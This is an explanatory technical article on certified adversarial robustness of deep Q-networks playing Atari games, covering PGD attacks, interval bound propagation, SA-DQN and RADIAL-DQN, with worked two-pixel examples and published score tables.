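# Does the certified robustness of Q-networks hold outside the certified perturbation ball?

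## Deep Q-networks, perturbation balls and certificates

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates, for each action an agent could take, the total reward that would follow. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known DQNs play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They play well, but a person who knows the network's weights can turn a winning agent into a losing one by altering every pixel by an amount no human player would notice. Several research groups have responded by training DQNs for which a computer can prove, for a given screen, that no alteration up to a fixed size changes the chosen action. The proof covers the set of images within that size limit, called the perturbation ball. Larger alterations lie outside it, and so do many ordinary ones, such as a brighter screen, a blur or a slight rotation.

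### How a DQN chooses an action

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s. It then receives a reward r and the environment moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once per step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the goal of learning is to find a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

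The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum when the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the largest value.

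Atari games have far too many screens for a table of Q-values, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to estimate them. They turned each frame grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave the network the last four frames at once, since a single screen does not fully reveal the situation in the game. The network has one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Training stores past transitions in a memory, draws random batches from it and reduces the squared error

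L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

where θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for an earlier copy that stays fixed during the update. Suppose the reward is 1 and the best Q-value in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.99 the target is 10.9. If the network currently outputs 10, the squared error is 0.81 and the update pushes the output upwards. Double DQN, a later variant that much of the robustness work uses, lets one network pick the next action and another supply its value, which counters a tendency to overestimate.

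During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. Once trained, it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value. All the Q-values can then shift without affecting play, as long as the same action still has the highest value.

### What a perturbation changes

The attacks relevant here change only what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that replaces the true state s with another state ŝ from an allowed set B(s) before the agent sees it. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the game computes the reward and the next state from s. The paper gives the example of a car that drives into a wall because a faulty GPS reading makes it plan its route from the wrong position.

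A perturbation can therefore lower the score only by changing the agent's action. If the agent picks the same action at ŝ as it would have picked at s, the game continues exactly as it would have, however much the Q-values have changed. An adversary that can change actions freely can eliminate the policy's entire value. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy is worth 100 from every state. An adversary that can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one reduces that policy's value to 0. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it observes.

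The set B(s) has to be small for the problem to be interesting. In most of the work on Atari it is a ball in the l-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change in any single pixel:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The number ε is the radius. A grey screen stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the papers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/255 therefore lets every pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to one grey level. Zhang and colleagues used this radius on Atari. The change looks tiny, but the ball contains too many images to test them all. Even if pixels could take only whole grey levels, an 84 by 84 frame would have three options at each of 7,056 pixels, and the number of possible images would have more than 3,300 digits.

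Attacks on DQNs date from early 2017, when *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) showed that DQNs are vulnerable to adversarial images and that these images transfer from one DQN to another. A month later, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on DQNs and two other types of agent on four Atari games, and found that changing each pixel by 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, often cut the agent's score by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) then reported preliminary signs that retraining on perturbed frames makes a Pong agent more resistant.

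### Three claims about robustness

Papers on robust DQNs make three claims of very different strength, and the word "robust" can stand for any of them.

- **Attack result.** The researchers attacked the agent with particular methods and its score held up.
- **Action certificate.** A proof shows that, at this state, every observation in the ball leads to the same action.
- **Reward certificate.** A proof shows that the total reward of an episode stays above some number, whatever the adversary does within its limits at every step.

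### Searching for a harmful perturbation

Most attack results come from projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a standard test for image classifiers. PGD can also be used to attack a DQN.

1. Record the action a* that the network prefers at the true observation. Start from that observation, or from a random point in the ball.
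2. Convert the Q-values into probabilities and compute a loss that grows as the probability of a* falls. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the edge of the ball any pixel that has moved further than ε from its true value, and return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues typically set the step to ε divided by the number of steps, so the search cannot leave the ball. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used, is the same procedure with a single step of size ε. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing robust agents, still offers both attacks with an l-infinity limit for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

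An attack can prove that a network isn't robust within a ball by finding an image there that changes the action, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues describe an image of a handwritten eight for which 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts found nothing that fooled a small classifier. Exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the classifier labelled a two.

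PGD in this form has a further weakness against game-playing agents, because it tries to change the action, and the new action may be just as good as the old one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sometimes saw scores rise under attack, and took this as a sign that stronger attacks are possible.

### Proving that the action stays the same

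A proof has to cover the whole ball at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that Gowal and colleagues developed for training, does this by pushing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. At the input, each pixel has an interval with its true value as the centre μ and ε as the half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

new μ = Wμ + b  and  new r = |W| r

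where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction moves the output furthest, so every weight widens the interval regardless of its sign. An activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to the lower and upper end of each interval. After the last layer every action has a lower and an upper bound on its Q-value. If the lower bound of the preferred action exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, no image in the ball can change the choice, and the agent has an action certificate at this state.

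The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The intervals always contain the true range but may be much wider, because at each layer IBP assumes that the incoming numbers can all reach their extremes independently. They usually cannot, since they depend on the same pixels. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case they enumerate every possibility, which makes them hard to use on large networks. Gowal and colleagues found that when a network is trained to keep its IBP bounds narrow, those bounds become fairly close to the true range. Certified training of DQNs builds on that finding by penalizing bounds that would let another action overtake the preferred one.

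A network with two pixels and two actions shows how much looseness can matter. Let both pixels be 0.5 and let

Q₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  and  Q₂ = x₁ + 1.5x₂

Then Q₁ = 1.5 and Q₂ = 1.25, and the agent takes action 1 with a gap of 0.25. Within a ball of radius ε, Q₁ can fall to 1.5 − 3ε and Q₂ can rise to 1.25 + 2.5ε. These bounds meet when 5.5ε = 0.25, so bounding each Q-value separately certifies the action up to a radius of about 0.045.

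The true safe radius is larger. Q₁ reaches its minimum when both pixels darken and Q₂ reaches its maximum when both brighten, so no single image produces both extremes. The action depends on the difference, Q₁ − Q₂ = x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its smallest value in the ball is 0.25 − 1.5ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.167. In the worst image, the first pixel is darker and the second is brighter. Because this network is linear, a single gradient step finds that image.

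| Radius | Lowest Q₁ | Highest Q₂ | Do separate bounds certify the action? | Smallest true gap | Can the action change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.38 | 1.35 | Yes | 0.19 | No |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | No | 0.10 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.75 | No | −0.05 | Yes |

At a radius of 0.10 the certificate fails even though the agent is safe. A failed certificate therefore shows only that this bounding method could not prove the agent safe. Gowal and colleagues remove the looseness of the final layer by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. This bound is exact for the two-pixel network, but in a deep network the looseness from earlier layers remains. Zhang and colleagues also bound differences, while Oikarinen and colleagues build their training loss from separate bounds on the outputs. The action certification rate, which is the share of steps in an episode at which a proof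 succeeds, therefore depends on the bounding method as well as on the agent.

### From actions to rewards

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a reward certificate as a lower bound on the total reward when the adversary may choose a new perturbation from the ball at every step. If the game is deterministic and starts from the same state, certifying the agent's action at every step of an episode also certifies its reward, because the agent makes the same moves and collects the same score. Zhang and colleagues obtained such a result in Pong for the starting positions they tested. They point out that other starts could lead to screens without a certificate, and that nobody can check every start.

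Finding the worst outcome of an episode with n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each may require playing out mⁿ different games. Ten uncertified steps with three actions each give 59,049 games, and thirty give about 200 trillion. A changed action also leads to new screens, which may lack certificates too. Oikarinen and colleagues note that one early change can send the agent down an entirely different path, so a high certification rate need not mean a high reward under attack. They propose an estimate that takes less computation, the greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single pessimistic path through the game.

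Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound on the reward an adversary can take away, but it is little help here. The bound is the largest change in the policy at any state, multiplied by a constant. For a DQN, that change is 0 if the action never changes and 1 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the constant is 19,802, while the best possible discounted total is 100. If the action can change at even one state, the bound is therefore larger than any possible loss.

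Reward certificates that tolerate some changed actions exist for agents that act on observations with random noise added. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends them to risk-averse decision-makers. These certificates limit the adversary with a budget for the whole episode, in norms other than l-infinity, which makes them hard to compare with a ball of radius 1/255. A change of one grey level at every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame has a Euclidean length of about 0.33. The same change on 1,000 frames has a length of about 10.4, so a certificate in the Euclidean norm would need a budget of that size to cover it.

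### Two ways to leave the ball

All these guarantees hold only within the ball. A perturbation can be outside it in two senses, and experiments on one can't be used to judge robustness to the other.

In the first sense, an adversary who knows the network still adjusts each pixel separately, but by up to three or five grey levels instead of one. In the second sense, the change is of a different kind, such as a brighter screen, a blurred picture or a tilted camera, and usually nobody has chosen it with the network in mind. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats altered observations at test time as one way of measuring how well a policy generalises, which places such tests closer to the study of overfitting than to security. Oikarinen and colleagues list the restriction to norm-bounded noise as an important limitation of their method, and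 name contrast and brightness changes as future work.

The two senses partly overlap. A screen brightened by three grey levels throughout is one of the images in a ball of radius 3/255, so a certificate at that radius would cover it. But an agent that loses to PGD at 3/255 may still cope well with the brighter screen, since PGD picks the worst image in the ball and the brighter screen is just one of the others. Even a large perturbation ball doesn't help when the picture moves. Shifting a white ball on a black background by one pixel changes the pixels along its edge by all 255 levels. A perturbation ball wide enough to contain the shifted image would also contain every other possible image, and no useful agent could keep its action fixed over all of them. Mądry and colleagues chose the l-infinity ball as a stand-in for images that look alike, and said that better notions of visual similarity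 were an important direction for research.

The two-pixel network shows why a certificate cannot determine which action the agent chooses outside the certified ball. If both pixels brighten equally from (0.5, 0.5), the gap between Q₁ and Q₂ widens, so the agent still chooses action 1 at (0.9, 0.9), more than twice the safe radius away. A second network, with gap 1 − 0.75x₁ − 0.75x₂, has the same gap of 0.25 and the same safe radius of 0.167 at (0.5, 0.5), but it switches actions once both pixels brighten by more than 0.167. An exact certificate at (0.5, 0.5) would be identical for the two agents. A new certificate at the brightened image would prove only that the action chosen there is stable, and that action may already be the wrong one.

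Whether certified training helps outside the ball therefore has to be tested by experiment. The relevant test compares a DQN trained for a given radius (1/255 in the main Atari work) with a DQN given standard training, which has no robustness penalty. It applies the same change from outside the ball to both and measures which loses less of its score.

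## SA-DQN: trained and certified at a radius of 1/255

Researchers who train robust DQNs usually compare them with State-Adversarial DQN (SA-DQN), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. SA-DQN is a Double DQN with one extra loss term, which grows when some image in the perturbation ball would make the network switch to another action. Zhang and colleagues derived this term from a general theory of agents that act on false observations.

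### Acting on false observations

A state-adversarial Markov decision process is a Markov decision process plus a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent in state s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation ν(s) from B(s) based only on the current state, and it does not change over time. Zhang and colleagues consider these restrictions realistic because many published attacks work one frame at a time on a network with fixed weights.

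The value of a policy π under the strongest adversary, written Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · E[ r + γ · Ṽ(s′) | s, a ]

As before, ŝ affects only the choice of action. For a fixed policy this equation has exactly one solution, and in a small environment a computer can find it by repeated substitution. The adversary faces an ordinary decision process, in which its actions are the observations it may show the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

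Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, because there may not be one that is best from every starting state. There is none in the three-state environment of the previous section. An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 0 from the first state and 100 from each of the others, while the coin-tossing agent has a value of 50 from every state. To keep the value of 100 from the second and third states, an agent must take action 1 there whatever it observes. The adversary may show it the first state at any time, so it must also take action 1 when it observes the first state, and its value from that state is then 0.

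Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such cases are rare in practice. The three-state adversary can disguise a state as one that calls for a different action. A change of one grey level per pixel normally can't do this. In Pong, for example, it leaves the ball and paddles where they were. Li and colleagues assume that the truly optimal action is the same throughout the perturbation ball. Under this assumption, they prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the strongest adversary, so robustness need not lower the clean score. They also prove that exceptions to the assumption can occur only close to states where two actions tie or where the optimal Q-values jump. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach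 to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns action probabilities directly. The assumption that the optimal action stays the same becomes less plausible as the radius grows, because a large enough perturbation ball contains images of different situations.

### From the theorem to the penalty

Zhang and colleagues bound what the strongest adversary can take away from a policy:

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

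with α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

V is the value without an adversary, and max |R| is the largest possible absolute reward in a single step. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The proof treats the attacked agent as a second agent with a slightly different policy and applies a known bound on how far the values of two policies can differ. The 1 inside the brackets accounts for reward lost immediately, and the other term accounts for reward lost later because the agent ends up in different states.

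If an agent goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and a perturbation changes both probabilities to 0.5, then D is 0.1. A DQN's greedy policy gives one action probability 1 and all others 0, so D is 0 unless the perturbation changes the action. If the action changes, two probabilities change by 1 each, and D is half their sum, which is 1. The bound then exceeds any possible loss, as the previous section showed. The theorem is therefore useful for a DQN only when no perturbation in the ball changes the action in any state.

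A quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent nothing to work with. SA-DQN penalises the Q-values behind the choice instead:

R(θ) = Σ over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a; θ) − Q(ŝ, a*; θ) ], −c }

The action a* has the highest Q-value at the true observation s. The difference in square brackets is the Q-value of another action a minus that of a* when the network receives ŝ instead, so it is negative as long as a* has the higher value. The inner maximum selects the image and the action a that make this difference largest, so it measures how close the adversary can come to changing the action, or by how much it succeeds. The outer maximum, with the small positive constant c, makes this a hinge penalty. Once the Q-value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least c on every image in the ball, the penalty stays at −c and its gradient is zero.

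The two-pixel network of the previous section shows the effect of c. At a radius of 0.10, the value of its preferred action exceeds the other action's by at least 0.10 everywhere in the ball, so the inner maximum is −0.10. With c = 0.05, the penalty is already at its minimum of −0.05 and doesn't change the network. With c = 0.20, the penalty is −0.10, and training widens the smallest gap in the ball until it reaches 0.20. At a radius of 0.20, the other action's value can exceed the preferred action's by 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05 and training pushes the two values apart for either choice of c.

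The full loss is the usual DQN loss plus the penalty times a weight κ between 0.005 and 0.02. Only the DQN loss depends on rewards. The penalty favors whichever action the network currently ranks highest, even if that action is bad, and it separates the Q-values of two equally good actions as readily as those of a good and a bad one. Training sums the penalty over a batch of remembered states, but the theorem needs the maximum over all states. A low penalty during training therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust in a new state, and each new state needs its own certificate.

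### Solving for the worst image

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at reasonable cost for a network of this size. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of SA-DQN with PGD and another with a convex relaxation of the network. The two methods err in opposite directions:

lead at the image PGD finds ≤ true maximum ≤ bound from the relaxation

Training with PGD lowers the rival's lead on the worst image the search finds, but a worse image may exist. The relaxation gives an upper bound on the rival's lead across all images in the ball. If training pushes this bound below zero, the true maximum lead is also below zero.

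The relaxation replaces each activation function with a looser condition that is easier to handle. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 as the image varies within the ball. The true output is 0 for negative z and z otherwise. IBP allows any output from 0 to 1, whatever z is. A linear relaxation allows only outputs between the true curve and the straight line that joins its two ends, so at z = 0 the output can be at most 0.5. Every true output is allowed, so the resulting maximum can't be smaller than the true maximum. The linear relaxation also preserves part of how each neuron depends on the pixels, which IBP discards.

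Zhang and colleagues combined IBP with a tighter backward calculation of this kind because other researchers had found training on IBP alone unstable. The combination takes a few times as long as running the network. On one graphics card, standard training took about 15 hours per game, SA-DQN with PGD took about 40, and SA-DQN with the relaxation took about 50.

All of these agents trained for 6 million frames. For SA-DQN, the first 1.5 million frames had no penalty, the radius then grew from 0 to 1/255 over 4 million frames, and the last 500,000 used the full radius. Zhang and colleagues warn that their clean scores may be lower than those in other DQN papers, most of which train for 20 million frames.

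### Earlier defences

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-DQN with two older methods. One was adversarial training, which Behzadan and Munir had applied to DQNs by having an attacker perturb half of the frames while the agent learned. They had raised an attacked Pong agent's score from −21, the lowest possible, to −5.

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) presents the other method, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN). Attacks during training can prevent a DQN from learning to play, so RS-DQN splits the agent into two networks. A Q-network learns from unperturbed frames in the usual way. A student network plays the game and learns to copy the Q-network's choices, and only the student undergoes robust training. In one version, the student receives a frame perturbed by PGD and learns to pick the action that the Q-network ranks highest on the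 clean frame. In another, it trains on interval bounds over the whole perturbation ball.

The version with interval bounds produced action certificates for Atari agents before SA-DQN did. At each state, Fischer and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which they could prove the action unchanged. The average radius ranged from 1.08 grey levels in Pong to 2.03 in Freeway, against practically zero for standard DQNs. The Freeway agent's average certified radius was about twice its training radius of one grey level. However, an average above 1 doesn't mean that every state had a certificate at one grey level. Some agents also lost a lot of clean score. In Pong, this version scored 5.1, against 20.2 for the standard DQN.

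### Scores at a radius of 1/255

The table gives the average score without an attack, then under a PGD attack on every frame. The attack has ten steps, except against RS-DQN, where it has four. SA-DQN appears twice, once trained with PGD and once with the convex relaxation.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 | 45,534 / 0 |
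| Adversarial training | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| RS-DQN | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN (convex) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Certification rate of SA-DQN (convex) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

An attack that changes each pixel by at most one grey level ruins the standard agent's scores in all four games. Adversarial training lowers the clean scores and gives almost no protection against ten steps of PGD. SA-DQN with the relaxation scores almost as well under attack as without it, and its scores did not fall further when Zhang and colleagues increased the attack to 50 steps.

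The SA-DQN and RS-DQN scores in the table are hard to compare directly because the agents were set up differently. Fischer and colleagues started from weaker agents. Their standard DQN scored only 222 in BankHeist and 9,407 in RoadRunner, so RS-DQN could hardly have matched the later scores. Their agents also took four frames as input, all of which the attacker could perturb, while those of Zhang and colleagues took one. The RS-DQN scores that Zhang and colleagues quote come from agents that were also attacked during training. Without the training attack, RS-DQN scored 11,920 in RoadRunner and 9,293 when attacked at test time, a much smaller loss than the one in the table. SA-DQN is still the stronger agent in most of these games, but part of its lead comes from the underlying DQN.

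Freeway is the one game where training with the relaxation clearly lowers the agent's score, from 34 to 30, with or without an attack. Li and colleagues later trained an agent with a different loss that scored 34.0 in Freeway without an attack and 33.7 with one, so the four-point drop comes from SA-DQN's training method and isn't necessary for robustness at 1/255. Loose bounds are one possible cause. As with the two-pixel network, a loose bound can fail to certify an agent that is already safe, and a penalty built on it would keep changing that agent. The relaxation in SA-DQN is tighter than separate bounds on each Q-value, but it isn't exact.

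### A perfect score with no certificates

In Pong, SA-DQN trained with PGD scores the maximum of 21 under attack, but its certification rate is 0, meaning the relaxation could not prove at any step that the action would stay unchanged. SA-DQN trained with the relaxation also scores 21, and its action is certified at every step.

The two versions differ because they minimise different quantities. Training with the relaxation lowers the upper bound on the rivals' leads, which decides whether an action has a certificate. Training with PGD lowers the rivals' leads on particular images but does not limit how loose the bound can be. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the missing certificates when they repeated the experiment, where the PGD version had a certification rate of 0 in three games and 0.25 in Freeway.

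A rate of 0 therefore doesn't show that the agent is fragile. But the PGD version is weaker in the other three games. Under attack, it loses 30 per cent of its score in Freeway, 19 per cent in BankHeist and 40 per cent in RoadRunner.

A high certification rate does not prove skill either. An agent that presses the same button on every frame has a rate of 1.000 at any radius, because it ignores the screen. The rate is informative only alongside the clean score. The BankHeist agent has a rate of 0.984 and achieves most of the standard agent's clean score, so it is a better result than the rate alone would suggest.

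### Why 1.000 guarantees a reward and 0.98 does not

If every step of an episode is certified, its reward is certified too, because the adversary can't change any move. The tested Pong episodes have this guarantee, since their certification rate was 1.000. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common label "certified defense" for this type of training, because such training can't provide certificates for unchecked data.

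A single uncertified step ends the guarantee, because the adversary might change the action at that step and lead the game to screens without certificates. At a certification rate of 0.984, an episode of 1,000 steps has 16 uncertified steps.

How much an adversary can lower an agent's score depends on which steps lack a certificate. Imagine a game of 100 steps that pays one point for each step the agent survives, and ends if the agent takes the wrong action at step 2. An agent with certificates everywhere except at step 2 has a certification rate of 0.99, yet an adversary may be able to cut its score from 100 to 1. In another game, half of all steps might lack a certificate because the choice of action makes no difference there. The certification rate would be 0.5, but an adversary could not lower the score.

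RoadRunner had a certification rate of 0.475 and no measurable loss under attack. It could be a game of this harmless kind, or PGD could be too weak to exploit the uncertified steps. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DQN with their greedy worst-case reward, which assumes that the agent always takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds can't exclude. In RoadRunner this reward was 0, although the same agent scored 44,300 under PGD and had certificates at 60 per cent of its steps. The true worst case could lie anywhere in between, since loose bounds can admit actions that no image in the ball would trigger. In BankHeist the greedy worst-case reward was 1,197 and the score under PGD was 1,237. These are close enough that a disastrous attack at this radius is unlikely, though the greedy path gives only an estimate of the worst case.

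SA-DQN's rate in RoadRunner also varies between papers: three report 0.475, 0.602 and 0.819, with similar scores under attack each time. The highest rate comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained SA-DQN with the official code, starting from an agent that had already had 6 million steps of standard training. A single published rate for a game this complex is weak evidence about the method in general.

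### The argument from sensor error

Zhang and colleagues designed SA-DQN with measurement errors in mind as well as attackers. Their paper opens with sensor errors and inaccurate equipment, and they use the adversary to prepare the agent for the worst measurement error that could occur. They also mention the "reality gap", the tendency of agents trained in simulation to fail in the real world. Sensing errors are one cause of such failures, so they believe a penalty like theirs could help real machines, such as a robot hand.

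Part of this argument needs no experiment, because a certificate covers any measurement error within the ball, whether it comes from an attacker or a cheap camera. But a radius of 1/255 is one grey level, which is very small for a camera. If each pixel has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, about a third of the pixels, or some 2,200 in an 84 by 84 frame, change by more than one level. A single such pixel puts the frame outside the ball. Even for noise this small, the argument depends on the assumption that stability inside the ball carries over to nearby images outside it.

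Zhang and colleagues tested random noise only on simulated robots, whose controllers receive physical measurements instead of images. Standard agents lost at most 8 per cent of their score in seven of the eight combinations of task and learning algorithm, so there was little damage for robust training to prevent. The exception was Reacher, in which a robot arm has to reach a target and scores closer to zero are better. Noise lowered the standard agent's score from −4.4 to −8.7 and that of the agent trained with the convex relaxation from −5.2 to −9.9, so robust training did not help there.

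Robust training sometimes raised the clean scores of simulated robots. The clean score of a walking humanoid trained with PPO rose from 5,271 to 6,401 with the relaxation. The authors take this as a sign that the penalty can be useful even without an adversary. On Atari, none of SA-DQN's average scores without an attack is higher than the standard DQN's.

Zhang and colleagues reported the Atari agents' scores on clean frames and under PGD attacks at 1/255. They did not test these agents with random noise, different lighting or a physical camera. Other researchers later tested SA-DQN with larger attacks and with brighter and blurred screens.

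## RADIAL-DQN and its successors: attacks at three and five times the trained radius

The best evidence that certified training helps outside the perturbation ball comes from agents trained at a radius of 1/255 and then attacked at 3/255 and 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues ran these attacks on SA-DQN and their own agent, RADIAL-DQN (short for "robust adversarial loss"). Under PGD at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still won every point in Pong, while SA-DQN lost nearly all. Other researchers have since tried different attacks on both agents, some of which do far more damage.

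### The RADIAL loss

SA-DQN's penalty depends on the largest lead another action can gain over the preferred one inside the ball. RADIAL-DQN's penalty depends on how far the Q-value bounds of different actions overlap. IBP supplies a lower and an upper bound for each action over the whole ball, and the penalty is

L_adv = E[ Σ over y of Qdiff(s, y) · Ovl(s, y, ε) ]

with

Qdiff(s, y) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or 0 if this is negative

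Ovl(s, y, ε) = upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + η, or 0 if this is negative

η = 0.5 · Qdiff(s, y)

Here a is the action the agent took in state s, and y runs over the other actions. Qdiff is how much worse y is than a on the true observation. Ovl is how far the upper bound on y's Q-value exceeds the lower bound on a's, plus a margin η. Training treats Qdiff as a constant, so gradient descent can't reduce the penalty by giving a good action and a bad one equal Q-values. The full loss is 0.8 times the usual DQN loss plus 0.2 times this penalty.

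In the two-pixel network of the first section, the Q-values are 1.5 and 1.25, so Qdiff is 0.25 and the margin is 0.125. At a radius of 0.04, the lower bound of the preferred action is 1.38 and the upper bound of the other is 1.35. The action is certified, but the bounds are only 0.03 apart, less than the margin. Ovl is therefore 0.125 − 0.03 = 0.095, and the penalty is 0.25 × 0.095, or about 0.024. Because the penalty is still positive, training continues to separate the bounds even though they no longer overlap.

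For this network, the penalty reaches zero only at radii below 0.023, half the radius at which the certificate ends. The same factor of two holds for any linear network, because its bounds widen in proportion to the radius. If the penalty is zero at 1/255, the certificate extends to 2/255. Deep networks may not follow this rule, but the margin gives some reason to expect protection slightly beyond the trained radius.

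The weight Qdiff makes the penalty larger when a mistake would lose more value. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.99 and their bounds overlap by 0.2. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.205, or about 0.002. If the second action's Q-value were 0 instead, with the same overlap, the penalty would be 1 × 0.7, more than 300 times as large. Oikarinen and colleagues accept overlap between similar actions because swapping one good action for another does no harm.

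SA-DQN instead requires the same gap everywhere, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. If two actions truly differ by less than that, the network can avoid the penalty only by raising one Q-value and lowering the other. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's predictions with the rewards that followed in an episode of Freeway and found that it consistently overestimated them.

The agent's performance depends heavily on the size of the margin η. With η at three quarters of Qdiff instead of half, the agent scored 896 in BankHeist and 4,870 in RoadRunner, and these scores stayed exactly the same at every attack radius up to 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues think the margin requirement was too strict and the agent fell back on a simple policy. A constant score across radii is therefore a good sign of robustness only if the score without an attack is high.

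### Scores under PGD

RADIAL-DQN starts from the standard agent that Zhang and colleagues released, which had trained for 6 million steps. It trains for another 4.5 million steps with the penalty, and the radius grows from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of these. Including the standard training, this took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

The table gives mean scores over 20 runs. The attack is ten-step PGD on every frame. Both robust agents trained at a radius of 1/255, and the last two columns also refer to that radius.

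| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Greedy worst-case reward | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 | −21.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
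| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 | 0.998 |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,196.5 | 0.976 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 | 0.981 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 0.602 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

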